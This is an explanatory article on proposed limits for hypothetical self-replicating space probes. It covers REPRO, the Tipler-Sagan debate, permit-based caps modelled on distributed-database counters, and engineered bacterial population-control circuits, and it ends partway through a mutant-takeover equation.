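# Population Caps, Occupancy Checks and Resource Quotas for Self-Replicating Space Probes

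## Self-replicating probes and the rules proposed to limit them

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds. Nobody has built one. Such a probe would travel to a nearby star, mine a moon or an asteroid there, build one or more copies and launch them toward other stars, where each copy would do the same. A probe and all its descendants form a lineage. The idea appears in writing on interstellar exploration and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no trace of other civilizations in a Galaxy old enough to have produced many.

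Writers often call self-replicating probes "von Neumann probes", after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann applied the theory to space travel, and they credit Michael Arbib with the first proposal for such probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib imagined machines that would reproduce each time they had travelled a fixed distance from home, so that the growing sphere of machines would keep a constant density. He also questioned whether this limit on copying would hold, asking, "What if they start to mutate?"

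### How a probe would copy itself

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) was the first engineering analysis. Robert Freitas started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. His probe, REPRO, has to stop in order to mine, so it must carry fuel for braking and use more fuel to accelerate that load. This raises the fuelled mass about two-hundredfold, to 1.07 × 10^10 kg. Nearly all of that is fusion fuel (helium-3 and deuterium); structure and machinery make up 5.6 × 10^8 kg.

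REPRO would cruise at about 12 percent of the speed of light and reach Barnard's star in about fifty years. It would enter orbit around a small moon of a gas giant and set down SEED, a 443-tonne package containing miners, chemical refineries, fabricating robots, computers and six stored copies of the full building instructions. Over 500 years, SEED would make more of its own parts and grow into FACTORY, a 346,000-tonne complex. FACTORY would then build one new REPRO every 500 years. Balloon-borne plants would extract the fuel for each one from the gas giant's atmosphere.

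The growth of SEED follows the usual equation for anything that makes more of itself at a steady rate:

M(t) = M₀ · e^(Xt)

Here M₀ is the mass that lands, t is the time since landing, and X is the mass of new machinery that each kilogram of existing machinery makes per year. In Freitas's design, X is 6.66 divided by 500 years, or about 1.3 percent a year, so the mass doubles every 50 years or so. If SEED skipped this stage and started building a new starship with only the machines it had brought, Freitas estimated that one copy would take 390,000 years.

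Freitas also used this equation to calculate how SEED's output depends on how long it grows before it starts building probes. After 1,000 years of growth, the factory would be large enough to produce three probes every two years. After 1,500 years, its output would use up a moon 100 km across in 33 years. The machines are the same in both cases except for the programmed date at which SEED stops enlarging itself.

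### What repeated doubling does

The population of REPROs grows only if factories build more than one probe before shutting down, since a factory that builds one only replaces the probe that arrived. If every factory builds two, the population doubles in each cycle of about 1,550 years: 50 in flight, 500 to grow the factory and 1,000 to build the two probes. After ten cycles there are 1,024 probes, and after twenty about a million. After 37 cycles, or about 57,000 years, there are more probes than the roughly 10^11 stars in the Galaxy. After 104 cycles, or about 160,000 years, the probes' combined mass would exceed that of all those stars.

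Long before then, the calculation stops describing anything possible, because the probes would multiply faster than they could reach new stars. In 57,000 years a ship at 12 percent of light speed covers less than 7,000 light-years, and the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. A lineage that kept doubling would run short of new stars within reach, and its surplus probes would pile up in systems it had already settled. A lineage could spread to every star without consuming every star if its members stopped copying once the neighbourhood was full. The best-known dispute about these probes is about whether they would stop.

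### Tipler, Sagan and Newman

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that nobody else in the Galaxy has ever reached the stage of building self-replicating probes, since none are here. Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of that paper, assumed that any species able to send radio messages between stars would also have rockets, and would soon have computers good enough to run a self-copying machine. With rockets no better than those of the 1970s, such probes would cross the Galaxy in about 300 million years. With ships at 5 percent of light speed and a century for each round of copying, they would take 4 million years. Astronomers of the time put the Galaxy's age at 11 to 18 billion years, many times longer than even the slower crossing. Tipler estimated that the first launches would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth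 of the cost of the Apollo programme, and the probes would carry on even if their makers died out.

Some letters printed in *Physics Today* in 1982, and summarised by Science Frontiers, objected that the machines would devour energy and materials, and that radiation might alter their programs and therefore their objectives. Carl Sagan and William Newman made the fullest reply in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they assumed a much higher copying rate than Tipler's, at which the probes should by now have consumed a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw material. They argued that any civilization able to build such probes would see the danger to itself and everyone else, and would choose not to build them. On this view, the absence of probes is evidence of prudence and leaves open how many civilizations exist.

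Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that the reply works only if every civilization always refrains, whereas the argument it answers needs only one exception. A reader of the 2012 article added that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, and that governments built tens of thousands of them. Freitas took a third position in 1983, arguing that an untouched Galaxy rules out only civilizations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology and is little evidence for or against those whose machines copy sparingly.

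Tipler assumed that a probe would make the necessary number of copies, then stop and explore the system it was in. He also suggested that a species could agree to settle only around stars without inhabited planets. He gave three answers to the worry that a copying error might free a probe from its makers' control. Designers could integrate the controlling program so tightly with the rest of the probe's programming that a copy without it would not work. Colonies in the settled systems could destroy strays. Or the makers could accept the loss calmly, since a machine of human intelligence would have a claim to freedom. The second answer requires someone in every system who can defeat the strays, and the third sets no limit on the probes.

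More recently, the space engineer Alex Ellery returned to the first answer in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022). He described a counter modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides until it can no longer do so. When the counter runs out, the probe's memory degrades and another routine corrupts the making of new control networks. Ellery added that preventing runaway copying requires several layers of protection, most of them still unexplored. If limits of this kind can work reliably, the danger of runaway copying is no longer a reason to avoid building the probes, and Tipler's question is open again. Otherwise, Sagan and Newman were right about the danger, whether or not their confidence in other civilizations was justified.

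### Whether anyone could build one

Opinion in 2026 is divided, and the subject of the disagreement has changed. Tipler thought that computers were the missing piece and that rockets were nearly good enough. Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), at the optimistic end of the current debate, argues that any technically capable species will develop self-replication because it is the cheapest way to explore. Ellery proposes 3D printing, with motors and vacuum tubes made from asteroid material.

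In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) objected that ore processing on Earth relies on gravity, water and air to concentrate useful elements, and that an asteroid offers almost none of these. Furnaces also need heat-resistant linings, which are made in furnaces. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts, but the remaining few percent are the hardest to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and even the plastic insulation on wires. Nobody has experience of a machine that has run for much more than fifty years. Readers replied that some asteroids are largely nickel and iron, that certain meteorites contain several percent organic matter, and that living things copy themselves from raw material all the time. These replies address the supply of materials better than the manufacture of parts.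 One reader who thought the furnace problem could be solved within a decade or two still called chipmaking the biggest hurdle by far.

Marinko's missing few percent could also limit replication. If a lineage could not make its own chips and had to rely on a stock from home, that stock would cap the number of copies even without a rule. Engineers have proposed building in such dependence deliberately. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on molecular nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, recommend that replicators require artificial "vitamins" not found in nature, and they forbid any replicator that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A fully self-sufficient probe would violate the second provision by design, so its limits would have to come from its own program.

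### Three rules and what they need

Proposed limits on self-replicating probes come in three kinds. An occupancy check allows a probe to copy itself in a star system only after finding no other probe or owner there. A population cap limits the number of probes, in total or per region. A resource quota limits the share of a system's material that probes may use. Each limit needs a unit to apply to, a measurement, and a decision based on that measurement, and every descendant must obey it.

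| Rule | Unit | Measurement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy check | A star system with a stated boundary | Whether another probe or an owner is inside it | Copy only if the search finds none |
| Population cap | A probe, and the region over which to count | How many probes exist, or how many copies a line has made | Stop at the set number |
| Resource quota | A share of a stated stock, such as one moon's metal | The original stock and the amount already taken | Stop at the set share |

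The entries are harder to fill in for REPRO than they look. In an occupancy check, the probe may judge an occupied system to be empty (a false vacancy), which leads to trespass or crowding, or judge an empty system to be occupied (a false occupancy), which stalls the lineage needlessly. Freitas also left open who counts as an owner. He asked whether an intelligent species owns its sun and planets, whether a visitor may freely use them if the species falls below some threshold of intellect, and whether the inhabitants' technology should matter.

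A galaxy-wide population cap is hard to enforce because no probe could ever learn the current total. A radio message takes 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, and the population could double more than sixty times in that period at the rate worked out above, one doubling every 1,550 years. A regional cap is easier because news from ten light-years away is only ten years old. The alternative is to count something local, such as generations, as Ellery's counter does. But a generation limit only loosely limits the number of probes. A limit of forty, roughly the number of times human cells divide before stopping, would still let a lineage that doubles each generation reach a trillion probes, ten for every star in the Galaxy. Builders could tighten the limit by dividing a fixed total number of probes among the offspring in advance.

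The resource quota is in one sense the mildest of the three rules. By Freitas's figures, a typical gas giant holds enough fuel for about 10^13 starships, and a 100 km moon holds enough material for about 40,000. A quota of one percent of one such moon would permit 400 probes per system, and the loss would be hard to notice. Freitas also expected that humans would try to destroy or disable an alien craft that copied itself on one of Jupiter's moons without permission. Such a craft could stay within its quota and still fail an occupancy check, so builders who care about both trespass and depletion need more than one rule.

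All three rules work only if the probes obey them, and obedience is the hardest requirement to test in advance. REPRO carries six instruction stores, and before launch the new probe takes its data from at least three of them, so that a fault in one store does not pass to the offspring. Freitas also argued that, at an error rate of one in a million, significant evolution would need about a million generations and so would come too late to matter in the first wave of exploration. That estimate is for the slow improvement of a design, but a single error might be enough to remove a limit. At the same rate, a population of 10^11 copies would contain around 100,000 in which a given instruction had failed.

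### A local limit and an unlimited network

A rule can also fail even when every machine follows it. Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", published in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955, describes such a case. After a five-year war, automatic factories go on producing goods for survivors who no longer want them and have no way to tell the machines that the war is over. One character asks whether there is some limiting injunction. Each factory must keep to its own operational area, but, as another character replies in the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, "the network itself is unbounded", and it has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

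The injunction fixes the allowance per area but not the number of areas, so it does not limit the total. Later in the story, as Centauri Dreams recounts, a factory shoots out pellets of microscopic machinery that begin to build replicas of the factory elsewhere. Each replica adds a new area with its own allowance. A character wonders whether some pellets could reach escape velocity.

The same would be true of probes. A limit of one probe per system would still permit 10^11 probes in the Galaxy, and a limit of one percent of a moon per system would let them use the material of a billion moons. Such limits may be enough for a builder who only wants to prevent crowding or the stripping of any one system. A builder who wants to limit the total would also have to limit the number of systems the probes can enter, or give the whole lineage a single quota that does not renew when probes reach a new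 system.

### Where the evidence comes from

There is little research on these rules for probes. Most of the literature is about whether the machines are possible and what their absence implies, and often only a paragraph covers how to control them. There are a few plans and simulations, and no trials.

Rules of the same form already operate in nature and in fisheries, where people have seen them work and fail. Some bacteria sense their own density and slow their growth, some butterflies retreat from a patch of sunlight that another already occupies, and fishery managers set quotas on stocks that they can only estimate. It is debatable how far these cases apply to probes. When a biologist commenting on the 2012 Centauri Dreams article gave examples of self-limiting organisms, another reader replied that machines can store and copy information almost without error, so their builders could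 rule out mutation. A third pointed out that HIV and cancer do not limit themselves. The comparison is weakest on copying errors, since engineers may well do better than cells. It is stronger on measurement, because a probe in an unfamiliar system would have to estimate what is there from incomplete signs, much as a fishery scientist does, and accurate copying would pass on any errors in that estimate.

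## A fixed number of copies shared out in advance: the Valdes-Freitas plan of 1980

A builder can cap a whole lineage of probes by choosing its final size before launch and giving each probe a share of that number to divide among its offspring. Valdes and Freitas (1980) worked out such a plan in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, the same year as the REPRO design. Francisco Valdes, an astronomer at Berkeley, and Freitas wanted to find out whether a civilization would learn more from a series of ordinary probes or from a single probe that copies itself.

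### How the plan divides the stars

The home civilization launches one probe to the nearest suitable star. The probe builds a fixed number of daughters, m, and each daughter flies to a star of its own and builds m more. Copying ends after G generations. The builders set m and G in the design of the first probe, which also sets the total number of probes, N*:

N* = 1 + m + m² + ... + m^G

Each probe explores one star, so N* is also the number of stars the lineage visits. With ten daughters per probe and six generations (m = 10, G = 6), N* is 1,111,111.

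The plan also shares out the stars, so that no two probes visit the same one. The first probe starts with all 1,111,111 stars, explores one, and divides the other 1,111,110 into ten blocks of 111,111, one for each daughter. Each daughter explores one star in its block and divides the rest among its own ten daughters, and so on until each block contains a single star.

| Generation | Number of probes | Stars in each probe's block |
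|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,111,111 |
| 1 | 10 | 111,111 |
| 2 | 100 | 11,111 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 111 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 11 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Nine-tenths of the probes belong to the last generation and never copy themselves. Every probe reports to its parent, and the report passes from parent to parent until it reaches home. For their calculation, Valdes and Freitas took the blocks to be shells around the first star, then treated each shell as a ball of stars around the daughter that receives it. They left the real shapes of the territories open.

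Valdes and Freitas assumed that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light. They counted only the tenth or so of stars that might have habitable planets as targets, which puts neighbouring targets about 13 light-years apart. A parent with ten daughters takes 550 years to build each one, including a share of the time spent building its factory. On these figures, the farthest first-generation daughter flies nearly 1,400 light-years, the last generation flies between 13 and 29 light-years, and the final report reaches home after about 61,000 years. Other ways of reaching about a million probes take longer. Two daughters per probe for 19 generations would take around 100,000 years, mostly because of the extra flights. A hundred daughters per probe for three generations would take about 170,000 years, because each parent would spend 50,500 years building.

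Valdes and Freitas fixed the total for efficiency, and did not discuss runaway copying. They looked for the values of m and G that would finish the exploration soonest without any parent building an unnecessary daughter. They concluded that ordinary probes visiting one star each are better for surveys of up to about 1,000 stars, and that copying probes are better than any ordinary kind for surveys of more than about a million.

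Limited copying has since also been proposed as a safety measure. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) answers the objection that self-replicating probes are too dangerous by noting that a civilization could ban open-ended copying and still allow a limited amount. The 1980 plan is a worked example of such a limit, but its model assumes that every probe arrives and that every descendant stops copying on schedule.

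### Why the probes cannot share a running total

Messages take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so a probe could not check an up-to-date count before copying itself. If two probes on opposite sides each had an outdated count that allowed one more copy, both would build one, and the total would exceed the limit even though both had followed the rule.

The delay matters even in the much smaller region of the 1980 plan. News from the farthest first-generation daughter takes nearly 1,400 years to reach home. If all 100,000 fifth-generation probes were building at once, they would launch about 250,000 daughters in that time. A count kept at home could therefore be wrong by almost a quarter of the limit.

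Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposed directing the probes from Earth. Each colony (a star system with a working factory) would report to and take instructions from the colony that launched it, and neighbouring colonies would coordinate their launches. Every hundred years, the colonies nearest Earth would transmit the question "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would send out an order to stop building probes.

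Such an order can end an expansion but cannot hold it to an exact number. Barlow's probes travel at 1 percent of light speed, so a radio message would overtake them. But if the frontier were 25,000 light-years from Earth when the order went out, it would advance about another 230 light-years before the order arrived. In a uniform disc of 400 billion stars, the probes would reach nearly two billion more stars in that time. Barlow suggested that builders could also write fixed limits on the number of probes or generations into the factories' software.

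### How databases keep to a limit without constant contact

Companies that sell from one stock through computers on several continents have the same problem on a scale of milliseconds. Customers have to wait if every computer checks the worldwide stock before each sale, but two computers can sell the same item if they rely on the last figures they received. Database researchers avoided both problems by dividing the permission to sell among the computers.

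The idea comes from escrow, the practice of setting money aside until a deal is complete. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a company doing business on several continents over unreliable communication links. An escrow officer withdraws the sum a deal requires from the company's general account, so the company can keep using the rest of its money if a link fails. The officer returns the sum only when it is clear that the other party might not have completed the deal.

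A database using this method tracks the lowest and highest values a balance could have, depending on which pending transactions go through. If an account contains 100 dollars and two withdrawals of 30 are pending, the balance could fall to 40, so the database refuses a new request for 50. This may block a withdrawal the account could have covered, but it ensures that the balance never goes below zero.

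The shares can also change over time. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994), in *The Demarcation Protocol*, gave the example of two airbases that must keep at least 100 aircraft between them. If each has 80 and agrees never to go below 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other. If the agreed minimums are instead 45 and 55, and the second base needs a lower one, the first base raises its own minimum to 50 and sends a message. The second base lowers its minimum to 50 only when the message arrives. The two minimums add up to 105 while the message is on its way, and never to less than 100. If the message is lost, the second base's minimum stays five higher than necessary, but the bases still keep at least 100 aircraft between them.

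Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, developed a "bounded counter" that works for any number of sites. If a stock of 40 must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights to remove an item, and three data centres might start with ten each. A centre uses up one right for each item it removes, and it can transfer rights to another centre. Only the centre itself can use its rights or transfer them, so its record of the rights it has used or given away is always complete. Its record of rights received from other centres may be out of date. A centre may therefore undercount the rights it holds but never overcount them, so it can safely act on old information.

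In a test across data centres in the United States and Europe, Balegas and colleagues gave clients a counter that started at 6,000 and let them reduce it. Clients using ordinary counters removed more than the limit allowed, and the excess grew with the number of clients, but clients using bounded counters never exceeded the limit. The method can also enforce an upper limit, using rights to add instead of rights to remove.

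### Copy permits

A population cap is an upper limit, and the right to add one probe is a copy permit. Suppose the builders issue 1,111,111 permits, use one for the first probe, and put the other 1,111,110 on board. To build a daughter, a probe must use up one permit, and it can hand over some of its remaining permits for the daughter to use. At every moment,

probes built + unused permits + lost permits = 1,111,111

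Building a daughter probe turns one unused permit into a used one, an accident turns unused permits into lost ones, and a transfer only changes who holds them. Nothing creates new permits, so the number of probes built can never exceed 1,111,111, and no probe needs information about distant relatives to keep to that limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, use a longer version of this ledger for AI agents that pass parts of a spending budget to one another. They also argue that agents who lose contact can safely keep spending only if each already has a share that no one else can use.

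The blocks in the 1980 plan are in effect permits for particular stars. A generation counter can also set a total. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, calculated that thirteen generations with two offspring each would give about 1.5 million machines. Permits are more flexible because a parent can divide them unevenly between its daughters, giving fewer to one bound for a sparse region and the rest to the other.

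### When permits disappear

If a probe fails on the way, the permits it carries are lost. If one voyage in ten fails, a star assigned to the last generation has a 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, chance of being visited, because six voyages in a row must succeed. At that failure rate, and assuming that the first probe arrives, the lineage would reach about 598,000 of its 1,111,111 stars across all generations. Losing a single first-generation daughter would remove a tenth of the programme. Plans with more generations lose a larger share of their stars. With two daughters per probe and 19 generations, the chance for a star in the last generation falls to 13.5 percent.

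An uncapped lineage does not have this weakness. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), it keeps expanding as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail, because the survivors replace the losses. A lineage with permits can replace lost probes only by using permits it needed for other stars.

A parent could reduce the damage by using one permit to build the daughter and sending the rest of the block by radio after the daughter reports a safe arrival. A failed voyage would then waste only one permit, and the parent could build a replacement. At the same failure rate, the 1,111,111 permits would lead to about a million successful arrivals. Waiting for the report would often cause no delay, because a new factory takes 500 years to grow before it starts on its first copy, and in that time a report and reply can travel 250 light-years each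 way. Only the long flights of the early generations would lead to a delay.

Radio messages can fail too, and a parent that repeats one must not hand over the same permits twice. Balegas and colleagues solve this by sending running totals. Each message gives the total number of rights one site has transferred to another, and the receiver keeps the highest total it has seen, so receiving the same message again changes nothing.

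### Why silence is a poor reason for a refund

A parent that takes back the permits of a long-silent daughter risks exceeding the cap, because the daughter may still use them. Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a budget of two payments, divided between two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's share to the common pool, where B spends it. Then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

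A longer wait would not have solved the problem, because when it ended the coordinator still could not tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation was late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. Without such proof, they write the money off.

For probes the waiting periods are much longer and proof is harder to get. In the 1980 plan, the nearest first-generation daughter flies about 640 light-years, so its first report is due after roughly 7,000 years. Suppose the parent waits 10,000 years, receives no report, and issues another 111,111 permits for a replacement. If the first daughter has only lost its transmitter, both blocks of permits are in use and the lineage can grow to 1,222,222.

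An expiry date would solve half of the problem. If the daughter's permits expired after 10,000 years, and its clock stayed accurate for that long, the parent could conclude that the daughter was no longer copying. The parent would still have no record of how many copies the daughter had already made, so the safe assumption would be that it had used the whole block. To recover the permits, the parent would also need evidence that the daughter had built nothing, perhaps from a probe sent to look.

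Barlow's scheme also responds to silence, but by stopping the copying. If Earth is still interested and only the radio has failed, the mistake reduces exploration but adds no probes. Under a refund rule, acting on silence caused by a radio failure breaks the cap. A builder who cares most about the cap should therefore not replace lost permits. One who cares most about coverage could issue extra permits at the start, but would have to accept that the total could reach the larger number if nothing goes wrong.

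### When permits multiply

Permits stored as numbers in a computer are easy to copy by accident. Spare copies, like REPRO's six instruction stores, work well for instructions because these never change, but a spare copy of a permit balance is out of date after the next launch. Suppose a first-generation daughter starts with 111,110 permits and has 55,555 left after launching five daughters with their full blocks. If its computer then fails and restarts from a backup made when it arrived, the balance returns to 111,110 and the lineage gains 55,555 permits.

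The proofs for databases do not cover this case. Balegas and colleagues assume that a computer that recovers from a crash has its stored memory intact, and Zhu and Wang exclude corruption of the trusted store. A data centre can nearly meet these assumptions by keeping several up-to-date copies of the data on different machines. A probe would have to keep its data intact for tens of thousands of years, with nobody to repair it.

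A parent should also deduct the permits from its own balance before it gives them to the daughter. If it fails between the two steps, the permits disappear and the cap holds. In the reverse order, the same failure would leave both probes with the same permits.

Permits for named stars would offer some further protection. The restarted probe would send its surplus daughters to stars where earlier daughters had already settled. If the newcomers checked for a factory on arrival and found one, they could stop there, and the lineage would waste some launches but gain no factories. Zhu and Wang use a similar safeguard, in which every payment request has a permanent identifier and the payment system makes only one payment per identifier.

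### A descendant that ignores its permits

Permits restrain only the probes that check them. In Zhu and Wang's system, an agent can spend money only through a gateway it does not control, and the safety proof depends on there being no other route. A probe has no outside gateway, because the factory that holds the permits also builds the copies. If one factory and its descendants ignored the limit and each built ten daughters, they would add 1,111,110 probes in six generations, whatever the rest of the lineage did.

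The chance of this depends on the number of copies. At Freitas's error rate of one in a million, there is about a 67 percent chance that at least one of 1,111,111 probes has a fault in a given instruction. But only 111,111 of these probes ever need to copy themselves. If the builders left the copying equipment out of the last generation, the chance that at least one probe able to copy itself had the fault would fall to about 10 percent. Barlow suggested something similar for the later stages of exploration, when most stars would get a reduced probe that could not reproduce. He estimated that this would cut the number of full copies by a factor of about 1,000.

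Another option is to make the permit hard to forge by using a physical part that the factory cannot produce, such as a computer chip from home. If each chip weighed ten grams, the first probe would need about 11 tonnes of them, a small addition to SEED's 443 tonnes. A restart from backup would not create more chips, and a descendant that ignored its limit would run out. But the chips would have to travel with the daughter, because a parent could not send them by radio after a safe arrival. At a 10 percent failure rate, the lineage would again reach only about 54 percent of its stars. The chips would also have to work after up to 61,000 years in storage.

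### The race for the last stars

A cap on numbers leaves open which probe goes where. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes that chose their own targets in a box of up to 200,000 stars. Each probe released one copy whenever it reached a star, and parent and copy then chose new destinations. In two of the three versions, a probe chose the nearest star that no other probe had visited or was heading for. Every probe had perfect and immediate information about all the others.

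The probes explored the first 99 percent of the stars quickly, and then progress slowed. With ordinary powered flight, the last 1 percent added about 40 percent to the total time. When the probes used the gravity of stars to gain speed, the last 1 percent nearly tripled the time needed to explore the largest box.

Nicholson and Forgan traced the delay to a race condition, in which the result depends on the order of events in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose probes A and B are each approaching a star and only one other star is free. A arrives first and claims the free star, although it is a long way from A. B arrives soon afterwards at a star much closer to the free one, but can't go there because A has claimed it. The free star then goes unvisited until A makes the long trip.

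This happened with perfect information. With signals limited to the speed of light, two probes could also set out for the same star before either heard of the other's claim. If they started 20 light-years apart, each would learn about the other 20 years into a flight that might last more than a century. REPRO carries fuel to accelerate once and brake once, so it could not easily turn toward another star. Both probes would arrive, and unless one gave way, the system would have two factories.

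Nicholson and Forgan suggested several remedies. A probe could stop copying itself if the nearest free star were too far away. This rule needs no communication and would also limit the number of probes. The fleet could reserve each star for the closest probe, but this requires up-to-date positions for every probe, which the light delay again makes hard to obtain. Probes could also leave beacons, or data boxes listing the stars they had visited and their next destinations. A later visitor could combine that list with its own.

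### Whether assigned territories prevent the race

Nicholson and Forgan noted that their fleet had no assigned areas, unlike the one Bjørk had simulated in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007). Bjørk's probes did not copy themselves. Eight large probes each received a wedge of the Galaxy's disc containing the same number of stars, and each released eight smaller probes that kept to separate height bands above and below the disc. Each small probe always flew to the nearest unexplored star in its own band, so no two visited the same star or had to exchange claims. Each could find its band by measuring its distance from known stars in the disc.

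Territories would do the same for a copying lineage. In the example of A and B, a sensible division would assign the last star to B from the start. In the 1980 plan, the last generation has no choice to make because each probe receives exactly one star.

The drawback is that no other probe takes over when one fails. Bjørk assumed that probes never fail. The last stars are visited late under the first-come rule, but with fixed territories and a 10 percent failure rate per voyage, 46 percent of the stars in the 1980 plan would never be visited, even if working probes were idle in neighboring territories. A parent that kept its permits until each daughter arrived could fill most of these gaps by sending a second daughter to the same territory.

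Territories also need boundaries that stay clear for the length of the plan. Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at tens of kilometres per second, or several light-years over 61,000 years. Some would drift across a boundary fixed in space, and two probes might then claim the same star or both leave it out. Giving each probe a list of named stars avoids this, although the builders would need a rule for faint stars missing from the lists.

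None of this works between lineages with different builders. Valdes and Freitas considered launching several first probes, which causes no conflict because one civilization can assign each one a different region. Two civilizations that had never been in contact would each divide up the same stars. If both followed the 1980 plan in the same region, there would be 2,222,222 probes for 1,111,111 stars, with both lineages inside their caps and every probe inside its own territory. Databases avoid this because all the rights come from a single source, and Zhu and Wang explicitly assume that each budget is issued only once. A limit that responded to local crowding, as some bacteria have, would at least respond to the other lineage's probes, but permits would not. The probes would therefore need a way to detect each other on arrival and a rule for which of them gives way, as territorial butterflies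 have.

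## Bacteria that limit their own density, and the mutants that do not

Many species of bacteria behave differently when they are crowded. Each cell releases a small signal molecule, which becomes more concentrated as the number of cells in a given volume of liquid rises. Above a threshold concentration, the signal switches on a set of genes in nearby cells. Biologists call this quorum sensing. Each cell responds to the local concentration, so the method doesn't require a shared population count over long distances. Probes could do something similar with radio beacons, copying themselves only while the signals from their neighbours were few or weak. The rule would cover probes from other builders only if their beacons were recognisable to the probes following it.

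Engineers usually borrow the quorum-sensing system of *Vibrio fischeri*, a marine bacterium. The protein LuxI makes a signal molecule, AHL, which passes in and out of cells. Another protein, LuxR, binds AHL and then switches on genes.

### A circuit that kills cells when they are crowded

In *Programmed population control by cell-cell communication and regulated killing* (2004), Lingchong You and colleagues at Caltech put LuxI and LuxR into *E. coli* and connected them to a killer gene, whose protein poisons an enzyme the cell needs to handle its DNA. As the population grows, AHL accumulates, the cells make more of the killer protein, and more cells die. When the density falls, AHL breaks down faster than the remaining cells replace it, and the population recovers.

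Three equations describe the loop:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/C) − hEN

dE/dt = aA − bE

dA/dt = vN − wA

N is the density of living cells, E the amount of killer protein in each cell, and A the concentration of AHL. Without the circuit, cells would grow at rate k until they reached C, the density at which food runs out. h measures how deadly the killer protein is. Cells make the protein at rate a and AHL at rate v, and the two disappear at rates b and w, respectively.

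At a steady density all three left-hand sides are zero. The last equation then gives A = vN/w, the middle one gives E = aA/b, and the first gives E = k/h, as long as N is far below C. Together they give

N = kbw / (hav)

The steady density therefore rises in proportion to w, the rate at which the signal breaks down. The population returns to this density after a disturbance if b + w, the combined loss rate of the killer protein and the signal, is greater than the growth rate k. Bacteria always meet this condition, because a growing cell dilutes its killer protein at least as fast as it grows.

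In the experiment, cultures with the circuit on and off grew almost identically for seven hours. The culture with the circuit on then peaked at 10 hours, fell to half its peak density by 12.5 hours, and settled within about a day. Its steady density was 117 million cells per millilitre, compared with 1.24 billion in the culture with the circuit off, and varied by less than 5 percent between hours 28 and 62.

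The Caltech team could also adjust the limit by changing the pH, because AHL breaks down faster in alkaline liquid. Raising the starting pH from 6.2 to 7.8 raised the steady density from 49 million to 195 million cells per millilitre, while the density of uncontrolled cultures hardly changed. The team estimated the breakdown rates from the measured densities, so the close match between the model and those densities is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The model also correctly predicted that the amount of killer protein per cell would stay about the same at every pH, which was a better test.

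Two further tests showed that the circuit depends on its signal. Cells without LuxI, which could not make AHL, grew without control. When the team added AHL at a dose harmless to ordinary cells, cells with the circuit on could not grow at all. A false or abandoned beacon would affect probes in the same way, making an empty region seem full and stopping the lineage there. A broken transmitter would make a region seem emptier than it was. If a tenth of all probes were silent, a lineage that stopped replicating when the number of beacons reached its cap would exceed that cap by 11 percent.

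The circuit also relies on differences between cells. If all the cells reacted identically, they would all die at once when the killer protein reached the fatal level. Identical probes would have a similar problem. Suppose a region has a cap of 21,000 probes and 210 of them fail. If each of the 20,790 survivors detects the shortage and builds one replacement, the population almost doubles. If each instead builds a replacement with a probability of about 1 percent, they build around 210 in total, give or take about 14.

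### How long the control lasted

Mutants that escaped the circuit usually appeared three to six days after the team switched it on. In 2005 Frederick Balagaddé and colleagues, also at Caltech, reported much longer runs in a microchemostat, a chip with culture chambers that hold about ten billionths of a litre. The density of cells with the circuit rose and fell repeatedly in these chambers for hundreds of hours.

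The small populations helped. Each chamber held between a hundred and about ten thousand cells, compared with about a billion in an ordinary culture. Suppose one division in ten million produces an escape mutant. A billion cells would then produce a hundred mutants every generation, while ten thousand cells would produce one every thousand generations.

Cell density can rise and fall regularly even when the cells are not sensing one another. *Oscillations by Minimal Bacterial Suicide Circuits Reveal Hidden Facets of Host-Circuit Physiology* describes a similar killing circuit in which density oscillated even though an accidental mutation had destroyed the part of LuxR that binds to DNA. Builders who tested a density rule on a small population of probes could wrongly credit the rule if the population levelled off because it had run short of material. To rule this out, they would have to disable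 the sensor and check that growth resumed, much as the Caltech team did by leaving out LuxI.

### The arithmetic of a takeover

A mutant that ignores a limit can be extremely rare and still take over, because its share grows exponentially. If R is the ratio of mutants to normal individuals and s is the mutants' growth advantage per generation, then after n generations

R(n) = R(0) · e^(sn)

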